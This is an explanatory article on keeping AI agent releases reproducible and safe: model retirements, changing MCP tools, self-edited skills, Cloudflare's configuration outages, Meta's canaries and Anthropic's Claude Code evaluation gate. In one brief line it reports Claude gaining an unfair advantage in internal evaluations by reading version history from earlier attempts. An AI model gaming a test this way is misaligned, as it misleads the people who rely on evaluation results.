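According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to one fixed version, even if the name has no date. The ID stops working when Anthropic retires the model. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, according to its *Model deprecations*. On September 30, 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and requests to that model have failed since November 30. Anthropic will retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027.

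OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months for specialized variants, but previews sometimes get only about two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten these periods. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice for its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, and a developer complained on the OpenAI community forum that this was less than the required notice.

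OpenAI is shutting down the first GPT-5 snapshot on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. A team that moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, as Nubank did, and stayed there would lose its live model and its old rollback target within five weeks of each other.

A baseline therefore becomes unusable as soon as any of its parts is no longer available. AWS's quarterly rehearsal is too infrequent to catch this, because a provider that gives 60 days' notice can announce and complete a retirement between two rehearsals. OpenAI's API can return a model's shutdown date, so a program could check every day whether the baseline's model is due to be shut down.

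The usual remedy is to build and test a second baseline on a newer model before the old one is retired. This can take a lot of work because prompt lines tuned to one model may not suit the next. The recommended replacement can also change in the meantime. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5. By November it listed GPT-6.1 Sol, so a team that migrated promptly ended up on an older model than one that waited.

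Some teams can postpone the move. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, and some cloud platforms that offer Claude set their own retirement dates. A team that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep it indefinitely, but has to operate it and may give up some quality.

Providers can also remove settings. Anthropic removed temperature and two related sampling controls from its API version dated October 21, 2026, and requests to that version that include them return an error. A team can stay on an earlier version, but newer Claude models still reject non-default values there.

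### Tools that other people run

Owners of remote tools often change them without notice. API Evangelist looked at 369 repositories in which companies publish their own MCP servers, and only one mentioned a planned retirement in its introductory file. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced the release histories of 515 MCP servers. By the latest version, their owners had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. In a separate check of hosted servers, the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks.

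To measure the effect on agents, Liu and colleagues had a language model make similar changes to 123 servers and gave agents the same tasks before and after. Scores fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Removing redundant tools or parameters made almost no difference, which suggests agents cope well with some removals. But the tasks didn't name any tools, so the test doesn't cover prompts that refer to removed parameters.

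*Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports that MCP's central registry doesn't version tool definitions, and that 40.6% of servers with several registered versions had changed their meaning or destination under the same name.

If the owner publishes the server's code, the bank can run its own copy at a fixed version. The bank then has to install security fixes itself, and the online service behind the tool may still change. If only the owner can run the tool, the bank can hash its definition at each connection and block the tool if the hash differs from the one in the bank's manifest. This protects customers from an untested definition, but the tool is unavailable until someone has tested the new one.

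The check also depends on what the hash covers. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a small personal project, the developer jkelly-dev1 tried eight changes, and a hash of only what the user sees when approving a tool caught one of them. A hash of a tool's definition also can't detect changes to the code behind the tool.

Kim and Kang built a more selective check that analyzes the server's source code to determine whether a particular waiting call would do the same thing on another version. Of six waiting calls, it allowed the three whose effect stayed private and blocked the three that would have become public, while pinning the exact version blocked all six. The check needs source code and a reviewed profile of each tool, so it can't be used with a closed service. A simpler precaution is to set every argument that affects security explicitly. When a call specified a private repository, both versions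 of GitHub's server made it private.

Since July 2026, the protocol has also let servers specify how long a tool list should be treated as fresh. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* explains that following this hint is optional. The hint indicates when to fetch the list again, but agents can't use it to request an earlier version of the list.

### An index that changes every night

The bank can build each night's index as a new snapshot, test it, and keep the previous ones. If the index stores documents as embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning), the manifest should also name the model that computed them, because searches have to use the same model.

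However, rolling back the index also restores outdated information. If the bank raised its card reissue fee on Wednesday, Tuesday's index would give customers the old fee, and it may contain articles that the legal department has since withdrawn. In most rollbacks the team will want the old prompt and tools with the newest index, which is again an untested combination. The team can avoid this by testing both the baseline and the live release against each new index. With simulated conversations like Nubank's, both tests would easily finish overnight.

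Microsoft faces a similar problem with Azure Front Door, which uses data that changes daily to recognize attacks and locate users. It rolls out each update in stages, waiting more than 12 hours in total. Since the outage, it has also run some critical services on a separate set of servers with day-old configuration. A bank could likewise keep yesterday's index on standby. But with long waits, an urgent correction to a help article would need a faster route, which would skip some of the checks.

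### When the agent edits its own skills

If an agent can edit its skills between releases, the manifest is out of date after the first edit. Customers are then using a combination of components that nobody has tested, and restoring the release listed in the manifest deletes whatever the agent has learned since.

AWS advises teams to detect drift, meaning differences between the live configuration and the approved one, and to correct it automatically. An agent's improvement to its own missing-card skill counts as drift, so automatic correction would tend to remove it regardless of its quality. AWS's *Design principles* limits automatic correction to cases where it is safe, which leaves the team to decide how to treat such edits.

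The bank could make skill files read-only in production and have the agent submit each edit as a proposal. The pipeline would build a new manifest with the edited skill and run the evaluation gate, so pinning would work as it does for edits made by a person. An agent that makes 20 edits a day would need 20 evaluation runs. Testing the edits in one batch would take only one run, but would make it harder to find the edit that caused a fault.

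If an agent's edits to its skills go live immediately, each edit should become a numbered skill version that records which release was running at the time. The agent's memory, which tianpan.co calls the part that can't roll back, needs the same record. Notes written under a faulty release remain after the prompt returns to its earlier version, and the agent may then treat them as instructions. With a release number on each note and skill version, the team can find and remove everything written under the faulty release. It would still have to check later edits by hand, since the agent may have copied the same mistakes into them.

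## Cloudflare in 2025: configuration changes that caused outages

Programs were writing and releasing production configuration long before agents could edit their own skills. On November 18, 2025, a file produced by one of these programs caused an outage at Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors to speed up pages and block attacks. The outage was Cloudflare's worst since 2019 and disrupted most of its core traffic for about three hours. A shorter one followed on December 5.

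### How a feature file stopped the network

Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely it is that each request came from a bot, and website owners use the scores to decide which visitors to block. The model depends on a feature file, which lists the request traits the model uses. Bot operators change tactics quickly, so a program rebuilds the file from a database every five minutes and sends it to every server.

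*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the failure to a change in a database system's permissions. Users query tables in a database called `default`, which draw their data from underlying tables in another database, `r0`. Users could already read the underlying tables but couldn't see them in the system's list of columns. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began making those tables visible in the list so that they could control each user's access more precisely.

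The program that builds the feature file queried all columns of the table `http_requests_features` without specifying a database. This had worked while only the `default` database was visible, but now the query also returned the columns in `r0`. The new file had more than 200 features instead of the usual 60 or so.

On each server, the software that handles traffic reserves memory for up to 200 features. When the software read the longer file, its check on this limit returned an error that the surrounding code didn't handle, so the software crashed and visitors got an error page. Servers with an older version of the software kept running without showing an error, but they gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that block bots would have turned away many real visitors as a result.

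The fault was harder to recognize because the engineers were rolling out the permission change gradually. The query produced a new file every five minutes, and the file was bad only if the query ran on an updated part of the database, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The team suspected a large attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to go down at the same time.

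| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers deploy the permission change |
| 11:28 | First errors on customer traffic |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers move two affected services to older traffic software, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | The team is confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | The team stops the release of new files and successfully tests an old one |
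| 14:30 | The old file is live worldwide and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

The team took 2 hours and 9 minutes to find the trigger and another 53 minutes to restore an old file, although the network can distribute a file in seconds. A program was still producing new files, which would have replaced a restored file within five minutes unless the team stopped it. The team then had to put a good file into the distribution queue by hand and restart the traffic software.

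A team whose prompts are written by a program, such as an optimizer, would face the same complication. If the program can move the "production" label, moving it back by hand only helps until the program's next release. The rollback procedure should therefore start by revoking the program's permission to publish.

### The outage of December 5

In early December, researchers disclosed a serious vulnerability in React, software that many websites use. Cloudflare (2025) describes how its attempt to protect customers went wrong. To inspect larger requests for attacks, engineers raised a memory limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. During the gradual rollout, they noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the new size. Customers didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers switched it off, using a system that changes every server within seconds.

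Cloudflare followed the standard procedure for this off switch, which it had used several times before to disable misbehaving rules. But it had never applied the switch to a rule that runs another set of rules. The older traffic software skipped the rule as intended, then tried to read the rule's results, which didn't exist, and returned an error. The bug had been there for years. Websites that account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic failed for about 25 minutes.

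The staged process worked for the change that engineers considered important, but the change that seemed harmless bypassed it. An agent team makes the same mistake if it sends every new prompt through an evaluation gate but turns off a tool directly in the settings.

Fast distribution also helped the recovery, because the correction reached the whole network in about a minute once engineers reverted the change. A team can keep a fast path for restoring configurations that have already run in production and release all other changes in stages. The off switch would not have qualified for the fast path, because it created a combination that had never run before.

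### Staged software, instant configuration

Cloudflare rolls out each new software version first to employees' traffic, then to free customers, then to growing shares of everyone else. If measurements get worse at any stage, the release system reverts the version automatically. Configuration changes went through none of these stages. Quicksilver distributes configuration to 90% of servers within seconds, so a customer's new security rule takes effect almost immediately. Cloudflare's own teams used the same system for their changes.

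Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), a report on the company's repair plan and its results, identifies this difference as the main thing the two outages had in common. It concludes that near-instant changes are often useful but rarely necessary. The difference also exists outside Cloudflare. Google's *Configuration Design and Best Practices* notes that code usually changes in small steps with reviews and tests, while one configuration option can change a system dramatically and is often kept where nobody tests it.

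Cloudflare finished its repairs in April 2026. The main new component, Snapstone, packages configuration and releases it like software. A team decides what goes into a package, which could be a single on/off setting or a data file such as the feature file. The team that owns each service defines the rollout plan, the measurements that show success or failure, and what to do after a failure. Snapstone then releases the package in stages, monitors the measurements, and automatically reverts the change if they get worse. Teams could stage configuration before Snapstone, but it took each of them a lot of work, and many changes went out without staging.

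Cloudflare also changed its servers to keep using the last good file when they can't read a new one, which it calls "fail stale". If no good file is available, each service either lets traffic through with reduced protection or stops it, depending on which does less harm. If the servers had handled the November file this way, they would have kept the previous list of features, and bot detection would have been slightly out of date.

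Some of the repairs concern the code itself. Cloudflare wrote down its engineering rules, including a ban on the shortcut that turned the November error into a crash. AI reviewers check all code against these rules, and code that seems to break one needs an additional human review.

According to Cloudflare, the same faulty file would now reach only a small percentage of traffic before the system detected it. This prediction is plausible because the November file caused errors as soon as servers loaded it. Releasing in stages is less effective against faults that take time to appear, as in the Azure outage three weeks before Cloudflare's, when bad data passed every stage. Cloudflare had another outage on February 20, 2026, before it had finished the repairs, which cut off some customers who bring their own IP addresses.

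Staging could also have shortened the search for the cause. In a 2024 talk at @Scale, Meta's engineering conference, engineers described releasing configuration to a single data center first. If errors then appear only there, the change is the likely cause. Meta has used this pattern to find the cause of many incidents quickly, and credits the extra stage with preventing several major ones. In November, Cloudflare's bad file reached every location at once, so the location of the errors could not be used to identify the cause.

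### How often configuration triggers outages

Engineers often describe configuration as a leading cause of outages, and Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* offers some support. It classifies a sample of thousands of postmortems (written reviews of outages) from 2010 to 2017 by trigger. Configuration pushes were the second most common trigger, at 31% of outages, behind binary pushes (new program versions) at 37%. Changes in user behavior came third, at 9%.

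These figures cover only Google, and the newest are nine years old. They count only outages that its staff reviewed. The list covers the top eight triggers, and their shares add up to exactly 100%, so the percentages may be shares of the outages with those triggers rather than of every outage in the sample.

A trigger is also different from the underlying defect. It is the event that sets off an outage, while the defect may have existed for years. Google lists root causes separately, and configuration isn't one of the top five:

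| Root cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Software | 41% |
| Failures in the development process | 20% |
| Complex system behavior | 17% |
| Deployment planning | 7% |
| Network failure | 3% |

In both Cloudflare outages, the trigger was separate from the underlying defect. In November, a bad configuration file triggered the outage, but the defects were a query that didn't name its database and code that didn't handle an error. In December, a switch triggered an old bug. If a team only reverts the change, another change can trigger the same defect.

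The shares also don't show how risky a single configuration change is, because that depends on how many changes there are. *MobileConfig* (Guo, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers of Meta's mobile apps commit about 15 configuration changes for every code change. If Google's configuration pushes had outnumbered its binary pushes by the same factor, each configuration push would have been about one eighteenth as risky as a binary push, since (31 ÷ 15) ÷ 37 ≈ 1/18.

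Hochstein (2021), in *Why do config changes keep coming up in major incidents?*, considers this explanation but doubts that it is complete. He suspects that companies put more effort into making code changes safe than configuration changes. At Netflix, for example, the deployment tool could release code region by region well before it could release configuration that way. People also rarely write tests for a configuration value. Hochstein presents these as guesses, without data, but they closely match Cloudflare's account of its own release process.

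Facebook's figure from the same period is lower than Google's. Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Facebook Configuration Management (Six)*, which summarizes a 2015 paper by the company's engineers, reports that 16% of high-impact incidents over three months were related to configuration management. The two companies may have counted differently, so the gap is weak evidence of which was safer.

The share can also change as a company improves its controls. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, an account by a Meta engineer, describes a period when configuration changes triggered large incidents more and more often. After Meta doubled the number of services protected by automatic canaries, the share of large incidents triggered by configuration began to fall. Meta introduced other protections at the same time, so the canaries may explain only part of the decline.

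### Automated authors at Facebook

*Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) describes Configerator, a system Facebook used to change its live configuration thousands of times a day. Thousands of engineers made these changes, and so did automated tools. Some tools regularly moved traffic between regions or ran load tests, and in an emergency a tool could move all traffic away from a data center.

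Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Facebook Configuration Management* reports that tools made 39% of all submissions and about 89% of the changes to raw configuration files, which Facebook stored as they were instead of generating them from source code. Only about a quarter of Facebook's configuration files were raw, but they averaged 44 updates each, compared with 16 for generated files.

Facebook had four checks for configuration changes:

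| Check | What it does | Does it depend on a human author? |
|---|---|---|
| Validators | Programs test rules that a value must always satisfy | No |
| Code review | A colleague reads the change | Partly, because the reviewer may need an explanation |
| Sandbox tests | Automatic tests run the change away from users, if it affects Facebook's frontend products | No |
| Canary | A few servers use the change with live traffic | No |

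A canary specification defines how the system runs the last check. For example, the system might put the new configuration on 20 servers first and then on a cluster of several thousand. For each phase, the specification lists the measurements to compare and their limits. One limit could be that the click rate on links for users with the new configuration must not be more than a certain percentage below the rate for other users. The canary took about ten minutes, and the change then reached hundreds of thousands of servers in about 15 seconds.

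A validator might have prevented Cloudflare's November outage. A check for more than 200 features or duplicate features would have rejected the bad feature file before any server loaded it.

Human judgment could weaken these checks. Continuous Delivery 2.0 describes an incident in which an engineer ignored a canary's rejection and released a change that caused crashes through a subtle timing bug. An automated author without permission to override the canary couldn't have released it.

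By 2023, Meta, Facebook's parent company, had also automated most of its software releases. *Conveyor* (Grubic, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 30,000 release pipelines over three weeks. Among the pipelines for services that run in containers (isolated packages of software), 97% released new versions without any manual step, compared with 12% of services in early 2018. These figures cover only the release of code, most of which people presumably wrote.

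Among these regular services, 5.4% of deployments failed, most of them early and with little or no effect on users. Developers later reverted or repaired 0.92% of the deployments that finished. Grubic and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on the rate of bugs that the health checks missed, because developers sometimes revert a release for other reasons.

Automation was less complete for Meta's largest services, 28% of which still required a person to approve the final stage. Their health checks are complicated, and no threshold gives both few false alarms and few missed bugs. In 41% of their deployments, the checks reported a problem but a person let the release continue.

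The machine-learning models in the study are the closest equivalent to prompts written by a program. Nobody can review a trained model by reading it, and 99.9% of the model pipelines released every new version automatically. The system stopped 14.3% of these deployments, and people later reverted or repaired only 0.012% of those that finished. That low rate may mean that the checks work well, or that people seldom notice a slightly worse model before the next one replaces it.

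When authors produce versions faster than Conveyor can release them, it cancels a waiting release once a newer one is ready. This is the usual reason that 59% of regular services' releases were canceled. The canceled versions still went through builds and tests, which helped find bugs early. Cloudflare would also need to skip some versions of its feature file if it ran a ten-minute canary, because it generates a new file every five minutes. An agent team could likewise test every edit an agent makes to a skill but run a canary only on the latest version that passed.

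Meta's *Trust But Canary* (2026), an introduction to a podcast with the company's configuration team, argues that faster development with AI makes such safeguards more necessary. Meta also uses machine learning to reduce false alerts and find the change behind a fault more quickly.

### What a canary can measure

A canary works no matter who wrote the change, because it only compares measurements, but it catches a bad change only if one of those measurements gets worse. Cloudflare's feature file crashed the servers, so the error rate rose immediately. A bad prompt rarely does this, because a model accepts almost any text as instructions. If a new prompt leads the bank's agent to promise refunds that the bank doesn't give, the agent still replies quickly and without errors. Cloudflare's older servers also failed without errors, giving every request a score of zero. Falling back to the last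 good file wouldn't help either, because nothing in the new prompt would cause the server to reject it.

Canaries can check for more than errors and crashes. Facebook's example used clicks, and Meta's health checks also cover user engagement and the correctness of results. Grubic and colleagues found that application-specific measurements played a significant role in detecting bad releases. The bank could track how often its agent hands conversations to a person, or how often customers return with the same question.

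These measurements vary more than crash counts, so a canary needs more data. Some faults also develop slowly. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2016), a blog review of Facebook's paper of the same name, asked whether a short canary would catch a memory leak or damage to a service other than the one under test.

Meta tests each configuration change to its mobile apps on 0.5% of users for 30 minutes, with another 0.5% as the control group, and then on half of all users for four hours. Guo and colleagues report that Meta ran 81,014 of these canaries in one month and caught 15 bugs, all in the larger stage. The small stage missed them because their effects were too slight to stand out from normal variation. Phones differ widely, and only a few people may use the affected feature during the test. Small canaries do work, however, in Meta's data centers, where conditions are more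 uniform. A customer-facing agent is probably more like the mobile apps, since its users ask about different things and many faults affect only one kind of request.

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much data the bank would need. Let *p*₁ be the share of conversations that go wrong with the old version and *p*₂ the share with the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each version needs about

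*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

conversations. Suppose the canary gets 500 conversations a day, which is 5% of 10,000, and the bank compares it with a control group of the same size.

| Fault in the new version | Change in failure rate | Conversations per version | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software crashes in some conversations | 0.1% to 20% | About 30 | 1.5 hours |
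| Needless transfers rise as much as after Nubank's manual revision | 22.4% to 34.0% | About 230 | 11 hours |
| Needless transfers rise slightly | 22.4% to 23.4% | About 27,700 | 55 days |

The bank's canary would handle only three or four conversations in ten minutes, the length of Facebook's canary. A person or another model would also have to judge whether each transfer was needless, and wrong judgments would increase the number of conversations required.

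More measurements can catch more kinds of faults, but they cause more false alarms. Meta's automatic canaries block a change if any one of them fails, so the chance that a safe change gets through is the product of their individual pass rates. In a hypothetical example from @Scale, a safe change passes three canaries 86% of the time. Adding three more lowers the chance to 23%, mostly because one of the new canaries is unreliable. Removing that canary raises the chance to 76%.

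To find unreliable canaries, Meta regularly runs each one on a change to a configuration that no service uses. The change can't do any harm, so every failure is a false alarm. Meta skips the canaries that fail too often, which has reduced the average failure rate of individual runs by more than a factor of three. By its count, skipping a canary may have let through one large incident. An agent team can run the same test by releasing an exact copy of the live prompt as a new version. If the gate or the canary rejects the copy, the cause is random variation in the agent or the scoring.

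Even when a canary provides enough data, a team can approve a worse version if it measures the wrong thing. This happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which did well in a test with users.

Whether a person or a program submits a version can also matter, even though the canary works the same way for both, because a program can submit far more versions. Suppose a check wrongly passes 5% of bad versions. If a program submits 20 bad versions and the check's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A team can reduce this risk by limiting how many versions a program may submit, or by using new conversations to retest any version that passes. If the retest has the same error rate and its errors are independent of the first check's, the chance that at least one of the 20 bad versions passes both falls to about 5%.

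## Claude Code in spring 2026: a harmful prompt line that passed its evaluations

An evaluation gate is meant to catch a bad version before a canary release exposes real users to it, but it can miss faults. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction about reply length to the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's evaluations had shown no regression during several weeks of internal testing. The instruction made the agent worse at coding, and Anthropic removed it four days later.

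### How an evaluation gate runs

In a worked example for developers, Anthropic sets up a gate for an insurer whose programmers use Claude Code. The agent reads its project instructions from a file named CLAUDE.md. One line prohibits logging the contents of requests or responses in the claims system, because they can include personal data.

The gate runs automatically when someone proposes a change to CLAUDE.md, the agent's skills, its hooks (scripts that run at fixed points in its work), or the tests. It also runs every night, which can reveal changes the team didn't make, such as a provider pointing a model name at a newer version.

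The team collects 20 to 50 real tasks from recent work, such as adding logging to the page that shows customers the status of a claim. For each task, the gate restores the code as it was before anyone did the task, deletes the tests so that the agent can't find them, adds the proposed configuration, and lets the agent work. Each attempt needs a clean start. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal evaluations by reading the version history from earlier attempts.

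Graders then score the result. The logging task has five exact checks, including that the project's own tests pass, that the agent hasn't deleted lines from them, and that a script finds no response contents in the log. A support agent also needs a second model as a judge, because no script can tell whether a reply explained a refund clearly. Anthropic recommends scoring each criterion separately and letting the judge answer "Unknown". It also recommends grading the result rather than the exact sequence of tool calls, since agents often find valid routes that the test's author didn't expect. Teams can still write exact checks for steps that must always happen, such as verifying a customer's identity before paying a refund.

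Graders can be wrong too. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991. After corrections to the test and a switch to a less restrictive setup around the model, Opus 4.5 scored 95%.

In the insurer's case, someone shortens CLAUDE.md and deletes the line about logging, which looks redundant because a skill and a hook already keep fields tagged as personal data out of the logs. On the next run, the agent logs the whole response. None of its fields is tagged, but one contains a customer's name and phone number in free text. The check for response contents fails, and the gate blocks the change until the line is restored.

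This gate runs each task once and requires every task to pass, which is strict for an agent that varies from run to run. If each of 50 tasks passes 98% of the time, a harmless change gets through only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Anthropic notes that a team may set a lower threshold. The team could also run each task several times, run the live version on the same tasks, and block the change if the success rate falls by more than a set margin. Because a threshold can be loose enough to let bad versions through or tight enough to block useful work, AWS suggests starting near the current baseline's scores and tightening later.

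Such gates do catch severe faults. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) tested one on two sets of support tickets by deliberately damaging the prompt. One damaged prompt lowered the share of cases that followed policy by 97 percentage points on one set and 93 on the other, and the gate blocked it both times. A suite of 20 tasks would be enough to detect a drop that large, but Claude Code's length instruction did far less damage.

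### Three changes in seven weeks

Anthropic's April 23, 2026 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traces weeks of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The model's weights and the developer API did not cause the problems.

| Change | Live | Models | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users who kept the default |
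| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Users who resumed a session after more than an hour |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Potentially every user |

The first change was deliberate. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen, so Anthropic changed the default to medium. Its evaluations showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic decided that the speed was worth the loss in quality. Users disagreed, and most left the setting at medium even after Anthropic made it easier to find. On April 7, the company restored high effort as the default. A gate can measure both quality and speed, but someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

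The second change was meant to save users money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the reasons for each edit stay available to the model. Anthropic's servers also cache recently processed text, which makes the next request cheaper, but the cache expires if the user stops working for long enough. To reduce the text that then has to be processed again, Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the program deleted it again on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. The agent became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The deletions also prevented the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users ran out of their usage allowance early.

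The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and employees' use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions.

Anthropic describes resumed sessions as a corner case, but some people use them constantly. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the programmer Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. A gate that starts every task in a new session can't trigger a bug that appears only after an hour's pause. To catch it, the team would need a task that begins with a saved conversation and a clock set forward.

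The third change was the length limit. Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor, and Anthropic adjusted Claude Code's prompt before releasing the model. The new line allowed at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail.

### Why the reports looked like a vague decline

From March 26 to April 6, some users had both the lower effort and the bug. For the next three days only the bug remained, and from April 10 to April 15, before the length limit took effect, none of the three changes was active. A user could therefore see the agent get worse, recover and get worse again. Two users could also describe different problems on the same day, because people who had set the effort to high by hand avoided the first change, and people who finished their work in one sitting avoided the bug.

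Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March but at first could hardly distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Finding and confirming the cause of the caching bug took more than a week.

Version numbers in the logs help in such cases, but an outside developer found useful evidence without them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that the agent had shifted from researching the code first to editing it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms match the three causes given in the postmortem, though the postmortem doesn't confirm every claim in the audit. A provider could calculate similar measures of agent behavior for each release and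 split them by prompt version, which is hard to do with complaints.

Users had no such version number. InfoQ quotes a commenter who objected that Anthropic had changed the prompt after publishing benchmark results for the old one, and who asked for at least a notice.

### Removing one prompt line at a time

During the investigation, Anthropic ran more ablations on Claude Code's system prompt, removing individual lines and measuring what changed. It used a broader set of evaluations than before the release. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately reverted the length limit.

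The postmortem doesn't say whether the 3% drop is relative or in percentage points, or how many tasks the evaluation had. If the success rate started at 70%, a drop of 3 points would lower it to 67%, and a relative drop of 3% would lower it to 67.9%.

A drop in one evaluation out of many is weak evidence by itself, because a team that looks at enough scores will find one that fell by chance. Here two models dropped on the same evaluation, which is stronger evidence, although both may have found the same tasks difficult for other reasons. Anthropic didn't need to be certain, since removing one line had little downside.

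Testing prompt lines one at a time can mislead when the lines affect each other. If two lines both ask for short replies, removing either one may change nothing, so both look harmless. Anthropic found that the length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. According to InfoQ, one Reddit user reported that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after the revert. That would make sense if the prompt had several such lines and Anthropic removed only one.

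A team can look for such combinations by removing lines in pairs, but a prompt of 50 lines has 1,225 pairs. Even testing the 50 lines one at a time would produce two or three false alarms on average if each test has a 5% false alarm rate. Removing groups of related lines first, then splitting up only the groups whose removal changes the results, takes fewer tests.

*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the Claude Code team later deleted more than 80% of the system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on coding evaluations. An older version included an instruction to write no comments by default, because earlier models often wrote incorrect ones. The new version's instruction is to write code that matches the surrounding code. The team had also found requests in which the system prompt, a skill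 and the user gave conflicting instructions about documentation.

Older models still get the full prompt, so a team that changes its model has a reason to repeat the ablations. "No measurable loss" also depends on how small a loss the evaluations could detect.

### How many tasks a gate needs

Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks and an edit lowers this to 67%. The formula for canaries also works for a gate that gives each version different tasks. For an 80% chance of detecting the drop and a 5% false alarm rate, each version needs about

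7.85 × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 3,800 tasks.

If the 3% was a relative drop, the number is about 7,600.

A canary has to compare different customers, but a gate can give both versions the same tasks. Some tasks are harder than others, and this no longer blurs the comparison. Only the tasks on which the versions differ provide information. If *d* is the share of tasks that one version passes and the other fails, and *δ* is the drop in the success rate, the number of tasks is

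*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − *δ*²) ÷ *δ*²

With *d* = 15%, for example, the edit might turn 9% of tasks from passes into failures and 6% from failures into passes. The gate then needs about 1,300 tasks. Each version still has to run all of them, for a total of about 2,600 runs.

The 15% is plausible because even identical versions produce different results that often. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs from agents built on three open models, with ten attempts per configuration at each of 500 programming tasks. A configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between its best and worst attempts. Scores varied even with the temperature set to zero, which should make a model's output repeatable. In one pair of runs, the text was identical for 93 tokens (pieces of words), then differed by a phrase. One run searched a single file and failed,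 while the other searched a whole folder and solved the task.

The agent closest to the 70% example solved about 64% of its tasks. The standard deviation of its scores was 1.1 points at one temperature and 1.6 at another. If the tasks vary independently, two runs of the unchanged agent would have different outcomes on about 12% of tasks at the first temperature and 26% at the second. At 26%, the gate would need about 2,200 tasks instead of 1,300. These models are older, and the results of more reliable ones probably vary less between runs.

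Smaller suites can detect only larger drops:

| Tasks in the suite | Detectable drop from 70%, different tasks for each version | Detectable drop, same tasks, 15% of results differ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19 points | 10 points |
| 300 | 11 points | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 3.4 points |
| 3,800 | 3 points | 1.8 points |

A "no regressions" result from a small suite is weak evidence. A gate with 100 shared tasks has only about a 12% chance of detecting a 3-point drop. Even if both versions get the same score on those tasks, the new one could be 7 points worse.

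A team can instead decide in advance the largest loss it would accept, say 3 points, and release a change only if the results rule out a larger one. A harmless edit needs about 1,300 tasks to pass this gate reliably. With too few tasks, the gate blocks good edits, whereas the usual gate lets bad ones through. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also sets limits in advance when it tests models for changes in behavior.

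### More tasks or more runs

Running each task several times is often easier than writing new ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that covers both:

*n* = 7.85 × (*ω*² + *σ*²ₐ/*K*ₐ + *σ*²ᵦ/*K*ᵦ) ÷ *δ*²

Here *ω*² measures how much the edit's true effect differs from task to task, *σ*²ₐ and *σ*²ᵦ measure how much each version varies when it repeats a task, and *K*ₐ and *K*ᵦ are the numbers of repeats. With one run per task, the part in brackets equals *d* − *δ*². Repeats reduce only the random variation. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

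If an edit makes every task slightly less likely to succeed, *ω*² is close to zero, and a suite of 100 tasks with 13 runs each works about as well as 1,300 tasks with one run each. If the edit instead makes 3% of tasks fail every time and doesn't affect the rest, the average drop is the same, but a suite of 30 randomly chosen tasks has a 40% chance of containing none of the affected ones. In that case, repeating the runs will not reveal the fault.

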